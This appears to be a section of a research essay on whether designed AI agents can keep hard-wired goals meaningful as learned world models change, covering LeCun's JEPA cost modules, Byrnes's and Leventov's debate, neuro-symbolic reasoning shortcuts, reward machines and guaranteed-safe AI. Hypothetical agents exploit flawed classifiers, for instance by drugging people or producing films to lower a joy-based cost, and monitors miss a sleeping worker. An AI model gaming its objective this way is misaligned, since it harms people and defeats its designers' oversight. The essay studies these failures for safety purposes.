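The most prominent current plan for a designed agent comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), written while he was at Meta, describes an agent that learns its world model but whose basic goal is a hard-wired cost that training never changes. LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

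LeCun claims that the design makes such agents safe. The slides for his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the blog Language Log, he adds that developers of language models rely on fine-tuning. Whether he is right depends largely on the input to the hard-wired cost.

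### The parts of LeCun's architecture

LeCun's agent has the usual encoder and a world model built around a predictor, which forecasts the next latent state. The two learn together by self-supervision, which means that the training targets come from the data itself. The system sees one stretch of video and has to predict the latent state of the next.

LeCun calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training favours latent states that keep as much information about the input as possible while remaining predictable. In LeCun's example of a car approaching a fork, the latent state might keep the car's position and velocity and leave out the trees beside the road.

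The cost module gives each latent state a number, with lower numbers for better states, so it is a utility function with the sign reversed:

C(z) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(z) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(z).

The IC terms are the intrinsic cost, which people write and training isn't allowed to change. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force on its body, a low battery, and the pain of nearby people. The TC terms are the critic, a trained network that predicts later intrinsic cost from the present state, so that the planner doesn't have to simulate the distant future. The critic learns from past states stored with the intrinsic costs that followed them. The weights u and v come from the configurator, a module that sets up the agent for each task.

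The planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control and have used it for decades. LeCun's later slides divide the cost into a task cost T on the final state and guardrail costs G on every predicted state along the way:

minimise T(z_H) + Σ G(z_t), summed over the steps t = 1 to H.

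A plan that ends well but passes through a dangerous state therefore gets a high cost. The planner computes G afresh for every plan it considers, however unfamiliar. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, which gives a network tendencies that may not carry over to an unfamiliar situation.

The guarantee has exceptions even if G works perfectly. LeCun's agent has a fast mode, in which a trained policy picks an action directly from the latent state without using the world model or the cost. The policy learns to imitate the planner, so its actions usually stay within the guardrails, but nothing checks each one. And if the configurator can set the weight of an intrinsic term close to zero, that term barely affects the plan, even though the term itself is unchanged.

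### A fixed cost and a changing latent state

In ordinary model-predictive control, engineers usually write the state variables as well as the cost. If one variable is the temperature of a boiler, a cost that penalizes high temperatures can use it directly. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, name the learned world model as the key difference between model-predictive control and LeCun's method. With a learned encoder, no variable is the temperature unless training happens to produce one, so a hard-wired cost needs a φ to recover the temperature from the learned variables.

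Suppose the designers solve this once by inspecting a warehouse robot's finished model, finding that the first latent number tracks the distance to the nearest person, and writing a guardrail that penalizes low values. The robot then keeps learning, or the company retrains the model on more video.

Nothing in the training keeps that distance in the first place. The April 2026 slides by LeCun (2026), *World Models*, describe a recent training method that pushes the latent states towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that has the same shape from every direction. LeWorldModel, one of the systems in the October 2026 measurements, uses it. Take any rotation R and replace

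Enc(x) with R·Enc(x), and Pred(z, a) with R·Pred(R⁻¹z, a).

As in the example with the diamond and the lamp, the rotation changes nothing that training measures, because the prediction errors keep their size and the Gaussian distribution keeps its shape. But the guardrail now receives Rz instead of z. If R swaps the first two axes, and the second one used to track the distance to the nearest shelf, the robot will keep clear of shelves and ignore people.

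A complete exchange is much more likely after retraining from scratch than during gradual updates, and the designers would soon notice a robot that never went near a shelf. They might not notice a guardrail that responds mostly to people and slightly to shelves. LeCun wants an immutable intrinsic cost to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", but in either case what the cost measures would change even though its code did not.

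The encoder may also leave out information that a guardrail needs. For example, a rule against damaging roadside trees could not be evaluated from a latent state that omitted the trees. LeCun acknowledges that the architecture of the encoder and predictor determines only implicitly what the model represents. His agent plans at several levels of abstraction, with guardrails at each, so the designers would have to translate every rule separately for each level. The higher levels also keep less detail.

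LeCun also notes that the gradient of the cost, which shows how to change any part of the system to lower the cost, can flow back through the perception module and be used for learning as well as planning. The designers would have to keep this gradient out of the perception module's training, or the module could learn to lower the cost by representing people as farther away than they are.

LeCun's paper suggests a way to make a model keep task-relevant information that could also help here: adding prediction heads, small networks trained to predict chosen variables from the predicted latent state. A head trained to output the distance to the nearest person is a φ for that variable. If it keeps training alongside the encoder, it will adjust to rotations of the latent space, and a fixed cost can use its output. But the fixed cost would then depend on a learned component, which would be reliable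 only in situations like those in its labeled training data.

This matters more for some items on LeCun's list than for others. The battery has a gauge, so the robot can keep collecting correct labels for a head that predicts the gauge's reading. The same is true of force and heat. These terms attach to a changing model almost automatically, but they are only percept goals. No gauge measures the joy or pain of a nearby person, and those terms are supposed to make the agent considerate.

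### A frozen classifier of joy

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) points out that LeCun's paper describes the social terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess at an implementation. In his version, people watch video from the robot and answer five questions on a scale of 1 to 10, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether a human is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the answers. The designers then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

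Byrnes describes an agent that straps people into beds and drugs them until they thank it deliriously. That plan might score well on all five questions, but this would mostly show that the questions poorly describe what people want. In his other example, about attachment, the agent finds that films of happy people also lower its cost. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain on-screen textures score better than any real person. No labeller ever saw these textures, so the classifier's training never determined how it should respond to them.

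The planner selects for the classifier's mistakes, as it would for those of any faulty φ. Byrnes finds the same weakness in the critic, which has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything in its memory. He thinks adding a penalty for unfamiliar situations may be promising, but expects the obvious versions to severely impair the agent's ability to learn and invent.

A commenter objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes latent states as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the classifier generalise better, since the model would already have separated people from pictures of people to some degree. But it makes labelling harder, because a latent state also reflects which aspect of a scene the model is representing. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on whether the latent state represents their physical state or their distress,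 and a labeller can't see which it represents.

He then asked how an immutable module can go on reading the latent states if self-supervised learning keeps changing them, which is the question that matters most for ontology identification. He wrote that he was confused about how this was supposed to work. LeCun's paper doesn't explain it, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists even the training of the critic among the details still to be worked out.

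### Slowing the model down

Roman Leventov replied to Byrnes, in the comments and in a separate post, that immutability is a matter of degree. An "immutable" module still changes, but very slowly, when engineers replace it between versions of the agent. Designers can also slow changes to the world model, so that the cost, the critic, the interpretability tools and people's understanding of the agent have time to keep up. He suggests that the most abstract levels of the model should change little over any five-year period, because he thinks the public would need about that long to adjust to a new kind of mind.

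Correcting φ regularly does address drift. In the earlier lamp example, the agent stopped making diamonds once the latent state had rotated by about 18.4 degrees. If each night's training rotates it by half a degree in the same direction, an uncorrected φ fails after 37 nights. If the designers replace φ every 30 nights, the error never exceeds 15 degrees. Slower learning gives them more time for each correction.

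This limits the agent's ability to learn, and that ability was the reason for not writing the model by hand. An agent whose abstract categories stay the same for five years can't make much use of a discovery that needs new ones. Slow learning also doesn't help with Byrnes's films, because even an agent with a frozen model can plan its way into situations that were absent from the classifier's training data.

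Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, also proposes new parts, including an "Altruism Controller" that records how much of each decision comes from social costs and how much from selfish costs such as power use or curiosity. Selfish costs would normally dominate when a robot works out how to open a cabinet, and social costs when it plans a day among people. If selfish costs dominate a plan for the day, the controller makes the robot plan again.

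The controller would catch some bad plans, but it relies on the terms it monitors. If the joy classifier responds to a textured film, the controller will rate a plan to make that film as unusually considerate. Leventov also suggests critics trained to judge whether a plan shows good science and good ethics. Byrnes replied that he wouldn't know, even vaguely, what code to write for them. Leventov says the modified design is not provably safe and agrees that nobody has solved the problem of an agent that tampers with its own cost.

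His suggestion closest to φ is to train separate networks that translate latent states into text people can read. The overseers would then have to understand only the states, not the network that produces them. Such a translator is the reporter from the SmartVault example, so training could likewise produce one that says what a person would believe instead of translating the state.

### Planning towards a picture

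The planners that researchers have built on these models don't use a hard-wired cost with terms for joy or danger. Someone gives the system a picture of the desired outcome, x_goal, and the same encoder turns it into a latent state. The planner then chooses the actions a₁ to a_H that minimise

‖ẑ_H − Enc(x_goal)‖,

where ẑ_H is the latent state predicted after the last action and the bars stand for distance.

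Gaoyue Zhou and colleagues presented DINO-WM in 2024. Its encoder is DINOv2, a network already trained on a huge collection of images. The researchers froze the encoder and trained only a predictor, using recorded behaviour without rewards. In simulation, the planner pushed a T-shaped block into the position shown in a target image in about 90 per cent of trials.

V-JEPA 2, by Mahmoud Assran and colleagues (2025), did this with real robot arms. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of video, and its action-conditioned predictor from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the researchers gave it a series of pictures showing an object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. It picked up a cup and put it in the pictured place in 80 per cent of trials, and a box in 65 per cent.

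LeWorldModel trains a much smaller encoder and predictor together from pixels. It reports planning up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pretrained encoders, and competitive success on several simulated tasks.

These systems get by without φ because the goal passes through the encoder too. The rotation that ruined the warehouse robot's guardrail does no harm here, since

‖R·ẑ_H − R·Enc(x_goal)‖ = ‖ẑ_H − Enc(x_goal)‖.

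If the encoder changes in some other way, the designers can encode the same picture again. The method avoids much of the ontology identification problem for the task "make the scene look like this", and a robot arm can do a lot of useful work with such tasks. However, the evidence doesn't cover learning during use, because none of these systems changed its encoder then.

The encoder also determines how much each difference from the goal picture adds to the planner's cost. Suppose the designer wants a cup on a shelf, and the picture also shows an open curtain. The robot has time either to put the cup on the shelf or to open the curtain. If a closed curtain moves the latent state by 4 units and a misplaced cup moves it by 3, opening the curtain leaves the smaller distance, so the robot does that and leaves the cup where it was. Researchers can limit this problem by photographing the goal in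 the same room with the same camera, so that little differs apart from the object, but a designer who only has a photograph from another room can't do that.

An encoder that represents diamond and glass identically puts them at distance zero. A good enough fake can also match the picture, as it could with a percept goal.

### Why a picture can't state a prohibition

A picture specifies the scene wanted at the end, but a guardrail such as "never hold a knife within half a metre of a person" applies to every moment of the plan and to a vast number of scenes. The person may be standing, sitting or asleep, and the sharp object may be a bread knife or a piece of broken glass.

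Designers could try to express the rule with pictures of what to avoid, adding a cost whenever a predicted state comes close to one. Suppose the forbidden scenes vary in ten independent ways, with five distinguishable values each, giving 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, kinds of scene. A thousand pictures that each cover only their own kind would cover about one in ten thousand. To cover the rest, the system has to learn what the pictures have in common, which means training a classifier of dangerous states. That classifier is a φ, and the planner will search among the scenes it misclassifies.

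The April 2026 slides reflect this difference between tasks and guardrails. LeCun's diagram of the general architecture has guardrail costs on the predicted states, while the only cost in his diagram of DINO-WM is the distance between the last predicted state and the target. The successes of DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2 are therefore good evidence for the learned model and the planner, but they provide very little evidence about the guardrails meant to make the system safe.

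People can state a prohibition in words, so a natural next step is to let them give goals in language. The V-JEPA 2 paper suggests adding a network that maps a written goal into the model's latent space. Given "put the cup on the shelf", the network would predict the latent state of a scene with the cup on the shelf, and the planner would aim for that state as if someone had supplied a photograph of the scene.

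This would avoid the need to photograph a scene that doesn't exist yet. But the network still has to learn from examples which latent states match which words, and it has to be retrained when the encoder changes. It also turns each sentence into a single target. Thousands of scenes satisfy "put the cup on the shelf", and any one of them will usually do. But for "no knife near a person", one typical bad scene is not enough, because the planner has to distinguish all bad scenes from acceptable ones. A language model could instead judge whether each predicted state satisfies the sentence, but then it would be interpreting the goal.

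### Inborn drives and imprinting

Animals seem to manage something like this. Their genes can't describe categories the brain learns only after birth, yet many animals reliably come to care about their parents, their young and their rivals. LeCun compares his intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and other emotions. Byrnes takes human kindness as evidence that a solution is possible in principle, though he says nobody knows how the drives behind it work.

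Biologists understand one case, imprinting, unusually well. A newly hatched chick follows the first conspicuous moving object it sees, learns what the object looks like, and afterwards prefers it to other objects. In nature the object is nearly always the mother, but in the 1930s Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him.

In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and colleagues at Cambridge showed that learning is only part of the explanation. They hatched chicks in darkness, showed some a rotating red box and others a stuffed jungle fowl, and later let them choose between the two. The chicks' preferences reflected what they had seen, but over the following day those preferences shifted towards the fowl, even in chicks trained on the box. Chicks that had seen neither object also came to prefer the fowl if they had had some other stimulation, such as time in a running wheel.

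Johnson and Horn then tested what the chicks were responding to. The chicks no longer preferred a stuffed fowl that had been cut up and reassembled at random, but they still preferred one with an intact head and neck. They did not prefer the hen to a stuffed duck, or even to a polecat, which eats chicks. So the inborn part seems to be a rough detector for something like a head on a neck.

Lesion experiments suggested that the detector and the learning depend on different parts of the brain. Horn and Brian McCabe damaged a region of the forebrain that chicks need for imprinting. The damage impaired the learned preference for the red box but left the preference for the fowl largely intact.

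The chick's brain therefore doesn't need an inborn concept of "mother". The detector directs the chick's attention to roughly the right object, and the chick learns what its particular hen looks like. In LeCun's terms, the detector resembles an intrinsic cost that takes sensory input in a fixed format, and the learned preference resembles a critic trained on its signal. When the latent states change, the critic can learn from the same signal again, so the fixed part never has to read a representation that didn't exist when it evolved. That would be a better design than a fixed cost on learned latent states, and the body terms with their own gauges already fit it.

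The experiments are less encouraging about accuracy, since the detector accepts a polecat. It works because the first head and neck a chick sees in a nest almost always belongs to a hen. Evolution tested it over many generations of chicks in much the same surroundings, and the attachment has to last only for the weeks in which a chick needs its mother. The chick also can't do much to exploit the detector's mistakes, because it can't build a head and neck that triggers the detector more strongly than a real hen's. An agent with the same kind of drive and a capable planner could build one, as Byrnes's agent does with its films.

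People are closer to that position than chicks are. Leventov cites social media, pornography and destructive cults as new things that capture drives that evolved before they existed. Most people still care about their actual friends and children, which suggests that inborn drives and learned categories can stay connected through a lot of learning. But Byrnes warns that this may depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, and he doubts that developers could give an AI such a childhood.

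## Do hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules avoid the problem?

A rule such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" is much easier to understand than a list of latent numbers. Neuro-symbolic systems try to keep this advantage while learning from data. A neural network turns raw input into a short list of named concepts, and the system then applies hand-written rules to them. A goal written in the same names still needs a φ, because the network that supplies the concepts is itself a φ, from images to names. The usual way of training this network doesn't ensure that each name matches the concept it is supposed to refer to.

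### Names that nobody taught

A survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrates the design with a car that must decide whether to stop. The network, called the concept extractor, looks at a dashcam image and gives a probability of 0.9 that there is a red light and 0.2 that there is a pedestrian. The rule requires the car to stop if either is present. If the two probabilities are independent, the system calculates

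P(stop) = 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92.

Developers usually train the extractor on images labelled only with the correct action, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The network therefore gets feedback only on the conclusions that the rules draw from the names it assigns, whereas in Harnad's account of grounding a teacher corrects the names themselves.

Suppose the network reports "red light" whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian. The car still stops whenever it should, so training doesn't correct the network. Then a company reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that allows the ambulance to pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrians are in the road. During an emergency, the network reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the rule allows the ambulance to keep driving.

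Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define such a *reasoning shortcut* as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. Marconato and Teso (2023) showed in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that these shortcuts are already optima of the training objective, so better optimisation can't remove them.

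### Counting the shortcuts

Write g for the true concepts in a scene, α(g) for the concepts the network reports, and β for the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network gets every training label right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of maps α that pass this test, minus one for the correct map. This count holds if each image shows its concepts unambiguously, the rule gives one label for each combination, and the network outputs the same concepts whenever g is the same.

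Three of the four combinations of pedestrians and red lights require the car to stop. A flexible network can map each of these three to any of the three, while the remaining combination, an empty road with no red light, must map to itself. This gives 3³ = 27 possible maps. One of these is correct, which leaves 26 shortcuts even if the training data include every combination.

Exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two things is true, gives a simpler and more worrying case. Imagine a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. A network sees photographs of the switches and learns to report their positions, but its only feedback is whether the rule then predicts the lamp correctly. Now suppose it reports both positions the wrong way round:

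| True positions | Lamp | Reported positions | Lamp according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, down | Off | Up, up | Off |
| Down, up | On | Up, down | On |
| Up, down | On | Down, up | On |
| Up, up | Off | Down, down | Off |

All the predictions about the lamp are correct even though every reported switch position is wrong. If the designers later write the goal "leave the upstairs switch up", the agent will push the switch down, and they could not have found this problem by checking the lamp predictions.

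A flexible network has 16 maps that fit this task, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the designers use one small network to read each switch separately, it has only four possible maps: report the position correctly, reverse it, always answer "up", or always answer "down". The two constant answers predict that the lamp is always off, so training rules them out, but reversing the position still fits the task.

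Whether the reversal works depends on the rule. It would fail if the task were to count the switches that are up, because two switches that are down would count as two instead of zero. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the rules, so designers can look for many shortcuts before training. The survey describes a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows and a procedure that checks whether the rules determine the intended concepts.

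### High accuracy with the wrong concepts

Trained networks do learn these shortcuts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three systems. DeepProbLog sums probabilities as in the car example, Semantic Loss penalises a network during training for breaking the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

One task was XOR with three bits, and another was adding two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination. Among models that fitted the data almost perfectly, all those trained on XOR and between 83 and 100 per cent of those trained on addition had learned a shortcut.

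When the researchers made the models process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero. For addition, this makes sense because when a picture shows the same digit twice, the sum identifies the digit. For XOR, having three bits probably helped, because reversing all three changes the answer, whereas reversing two, as on the staircase, does not.

Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out most combinations. In one version of the addition task, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A model can then swap even and odd digits and still get the sums right. For example, it can read a 4 and an 8 as a 5 and a 7, since both pairs add to 12. Performance was measured by F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The three systems scored between 85 and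 99 on the sums, but below 1 on the digits.

They also used real driving scenes from the BDD-OIA dataset, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Low concept scores can also reflect ordinary perception errors, because these scenes are much harder to read than handwritten digits. But they found that for some actions the network output the same set of concepts for every scene, which looks much more like a shortcut.

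### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the driving scenes this raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while the action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. Part of the remaining error came from poor labels, since many scenes that called for a left turn had the relevant concepts marked as absent. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts to exclude every shortcut. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, though the rules exclude some of them.

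The version of digit addition with 16 pairs shows how unevenly the remedies work. These are the F1 scores for the digits:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
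| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction requires the system to redraw the image from its concepts, plus some extra variables for style. This discourages it from using one name for two different digits, but it can redraw the image just as well if it swaps their names. Reconstruction also needs an additional network, and redrawing a street is much harder than redrawing a digit. The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the names about equally often, but doesn't make it use them correctly. Combining the penalty with concept labels worked much better for two of the systems than either did alone.

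Another remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. In a separate experiment with three kinds of digit pair, models trained only on sums scored about 0 on the digits, while models trained on both sums and products scored between 98.3 and 99.8. This was the most successful remedy in the digit experiments, but it requires finding suitable tasks and labelling the answers.

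The survey claims that only the correct reading fits both the sum and the product for a picture of 4 and 5 and a picture of 3 and 2. This isn't quite right, because swapping the names of 4 and 5 changes neither their sum (9) nor their product (20). A third task, which asks whether the first digit is larger, would rule out this swap.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tries to reduce the number of labels needed by giving the network only a few labelled examples of each concept. The network classifies new inputs by their similarity to those examples. This works if examples of a concept lie close together in the network's internal space, as digits tend to. According to the survey, researchers have tested four remedies on the driving scenes, including this one and concept labels, and none removed all the shortcuts.

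Designers who can't remove a shortcut may still be able to detect it. A method called bears trains several extractors and encourages them to learn different concepts. One might report pedestrians as red lights, while another reports red lights as pedestrians. Their average is uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, on which they agree. According to the survey, five to ten extractors are usually enough, and asking people to label the most uncertain concepts reduces the number of labels needed. A planner could also check with a person before acting on an uncertain concept. But agreement doesn't prove that a concept is correct, because all the extractors could have learned the same shortcut.

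The system also has to track how its uncertainties are related. Suppose one extractor correctly reads the staircase switches as up and down, while another reads them as down and up. If the system stores only a 50 per cent probability of each switch being up, it will give a 25 per cent probability to both being up, although neither extractor produced that reading. It would then sometimes predict that the lamp is off when it is on.

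### Reward machines

Reward machines apply the same division between names and rules to goals. A *reward machine* is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed list of states that moves between them when certain events occur. For an agent that must fetch a key and then open a door, it could be:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key yet | "has key" | Key fetched | 0 |
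| Key fetched | "door open" | Finished | 1 |

The machine ignores any other event. Opening the door without the key earns no reward, even though the open door looks the same either way. Each state of the machine "encodes how far the agent has advanced toward the goal" (*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, 2026).

People can read and check this table, but the environment supplies only camera images or physical states. A *labelling function* L has to turn each step into the events that occurred. If the environment moves from s to s′ after action a, the machine's next state is

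u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)),

where u is its current state and δ is the table of transitions. The machine plays the part of U, and L plays the part of φ. A mistake in L can also last longer than a mistake in an ordinary φ. If L reports "has key" once by mistake, the machine stays in "key fetched" and will reward the agent for opening the door without the key.

Most work on reward machines has assumed that L is correct. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that had only an unreliable estimate of L. The agents received the true rewards in training but had to act without access to L.

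In one environment, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It gives one cell of pyrite a 60 per cent chance of being gold. A simple method rounds this up to "gold", so the robot often digs there and goes straight to the depot with nothing of value.

Keeping the probabilities instead of rounding them led to a different error. Suppose the robot thinks a cell has a 30 per cent chance of containing gold. The method treats each dig as a new, independent chance, so after k digs its estimated probability of having gold is

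1 − 0.7ᵏ.

This rises to 51 per cent after two digs and 92 per cent after seven. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so the true probability stays at 30 per cent. The trained robot dug in the same place repeatedly.

The same methods failed in less obvious ways in other cases. A delivery robot using the rounding method often reversed through red lights because its forward-facing camera couldn't see the traffic light when it backed into a junction. A cleaning robot that kept the probabilities instead of rounding them often stayed in the foyer, where it couldn't see the kitchen, while its estimated probability that the chores were done rose at every step.

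A third method worked well in all four environments, with results close to those of an agent that had the true L. It predicts the machine's state directly from everything the agent has observed, so it can learn that digging twice in one cell gives no new chance of gold. In the three larger environments, it learned from 2,000 episodes labelled with the machine's true state. The method needs a separate predictor for each task, and Li and colleagues warn that some events may be too rare to provide enough training data. They also found that GPT-4o, without task-specific training, labelled the traffic scenes nearly as well as a network trained for the purpose.

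These agents misbehaved even though they had learned from true rewards. A designed agent whose planner used the machine's rewards as given would be worse off, because it would have no separate reward to correct its mistakes.

### Learning the labels from rewards

Designers could try to learn L from the rewards instead of from labelled events. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) does this with a network that gives each possible event a probability in each state. The designers supply the machine, and the network learns which events would explain the rewards.

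This brings back reasoning shortcuts. Suppose the machine gives a reward once the agent has collected both a key and a lamp, in either order. Swapping the two names changes none of the rewards, so the network may learn them the wrong way round. If it does, an agent that later has to fetch only the lamp would bring the key. *Neural Reward Machines* includes an algorithm for finding the shortcuts that a given task doesn't rule out, so designers could discover this before they reuse the network.

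*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) applies the method to agents that follow many different instructions written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements such as "eventually reach the door" and "never enter the water". Earlier work on such agents usually assumed that the events were already known. Training on several instructions could also help rule out shortcuts, for the same reason that products helped with sums. One instruction might require the key before the lamp, and a model that swapped the two names would then predict the wrong reward.

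### Information that leaks through the names

Concept labels prevent many shortcuts, but even an accurately named concept can carry information beyond what its name describes. Researchers have studied this in *concept bottleneck models*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. One network predicts labelled concepts from an image, and another predicts the final answer from those concepts. The second step is usually learned, unlike the rules in a neuro-symbolic system. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes training the two networks separately, one after the other, or together.

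The concepts usually reach the second network as probabilities. Suppose a model reports "diamond" with a score of 0.95 when the lamp is on and 0.90 when it is off. Both scores correctly indicate a diamond, but the second network can also use the difference to tell whether the lamp is on. This is called *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts it as leakage about the task when

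I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

which means that the predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the final answer Y than the true concept C does.

Leakage could mislead a planner too. If U adds up the diamond scores, the agent gains 0.05 for each diamond by turning on the lamp. With 30 diamonds on the table, it gains 1.5 points, more than it would by making another diamond. The concept would still pass a test that only checked whether its score was above 0.5.

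Designers could round the scores to 0 or 1, which would remove the lamp's influence in this example. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage is weaker with rounded concepts but doesn't disappear. Rounding also discards the uncertainty that the planner could have used to decide when to ask for help. Giving each concept a longer list of numbers can improve accuracy, but this tends to increase leakage, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

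A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. The original bottleneck design had a task leakage score of 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### One place to test

Hybrids still need φ, but they put it in a known place, the extractor. Designers can test whether the symbol "red light" corresponds to actual red lights by running the extractor on labelled scenes and comparing its outputs with the labels. With a probe, they would first have to find the concept among hundreds of latent numbers.

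This makes some errors easy to find and fix. If a network reverses the staircase switches, a few photographs with labelled positions will reveal the error, and the designers only have to swap the names "up" and "down". But renaming can't help if the network classifies pedestrians and red lights as the same thing, because its output no longer distinguishes them.

The choice of test scenes matters more for errors like that one. A scene with both a pedestrian and a red light may not reveal it, so the designers need scenes with a pedestrian and no red light. If these make up 2 per cent of their images, a random sample of 100 has about a 13 per cent chance of containing none. The designers can avoid this by looking for such scenes deliberately, because they can tell from the rules, though not from a list of latent numbers, which concepts the network could confuse.

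A world model that predicts only the named concepts is as limited as a hand-written one, and can't take account of ice on the road unless someone included "ice". Engineers can add a bypass that passes unnamed information from the image to later parts of the system, but then the named concepts no longer explain all the system's decisions. For a designed agent, a reasonable compromise is to let the world model use everything while U reads only the named concepts. The designers then have to test the extractor again after each update to the world model, as with any φ over a learned model.

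## Can fixing the model, asking people or using a language model avoid the problem?

Designers who would rather not retest an extractor after every update can instead keep the whole world model in terms that people understand, or let the agent learn only between releases. They can also have the agent ask people whenever a goal's meaning is unclear. Or they can write the goal in ordinary English and let a large language model interpret it.

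### Proofs about a readable model

"Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of proposals built around world models that people can inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within that model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI system itself can remain unreadable, because the verifier can check its outputs instead of its reasoning.

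Suppose a warehouse robot must never be moving within a metre of a person. Nobody can predict exactly where each worker will walk, but the world model can allow for every path at speeds of up to 2 metres per second. If the robot takes one second and half a metre to stop, it has to start braking whenever someone is within 3.5 metres. A verifier can prove that this rule is enough for every path the model allows. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, calls such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that its claims are true but not exact.

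The proof applies to whatever the model classifies as a person, so the robot still needs a φ that recognises people. Dalrymple and colleagues include such a φ in their ranking of specifications, which runs from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything people might want, in every context). At level 4, the specification is written in logic but uses neural networks as φ, to provide "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". At level 6, people write comprehensive specifications entirely by hand, which takes a great deal of work.

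Critics argue that the proofs don't cover the physical world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's code would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 per cent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the point more generally in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

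Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. She also proposes a runtime monitor, which compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious controller when they disagree. This works well against a model that predicts badly, but poorly against a term that refers to the wrong things. If a worker is asleep under a tarpaulin and φ classifies the shape as freight, the model correctly predicts that the shape will lie still. The monitor therefore detects no disagreement, and the proof doesn't cover how close the robot may come to the worker.

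The same gap affects the usual way of discounting a proof for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, a plan proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one error in 10,000 steps and a plan of 1,000 steps, this is about 90 per cent. But designers usually estimate ε from failed predictions, and the sleeping worker causes none.

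### ARIA's change of direction

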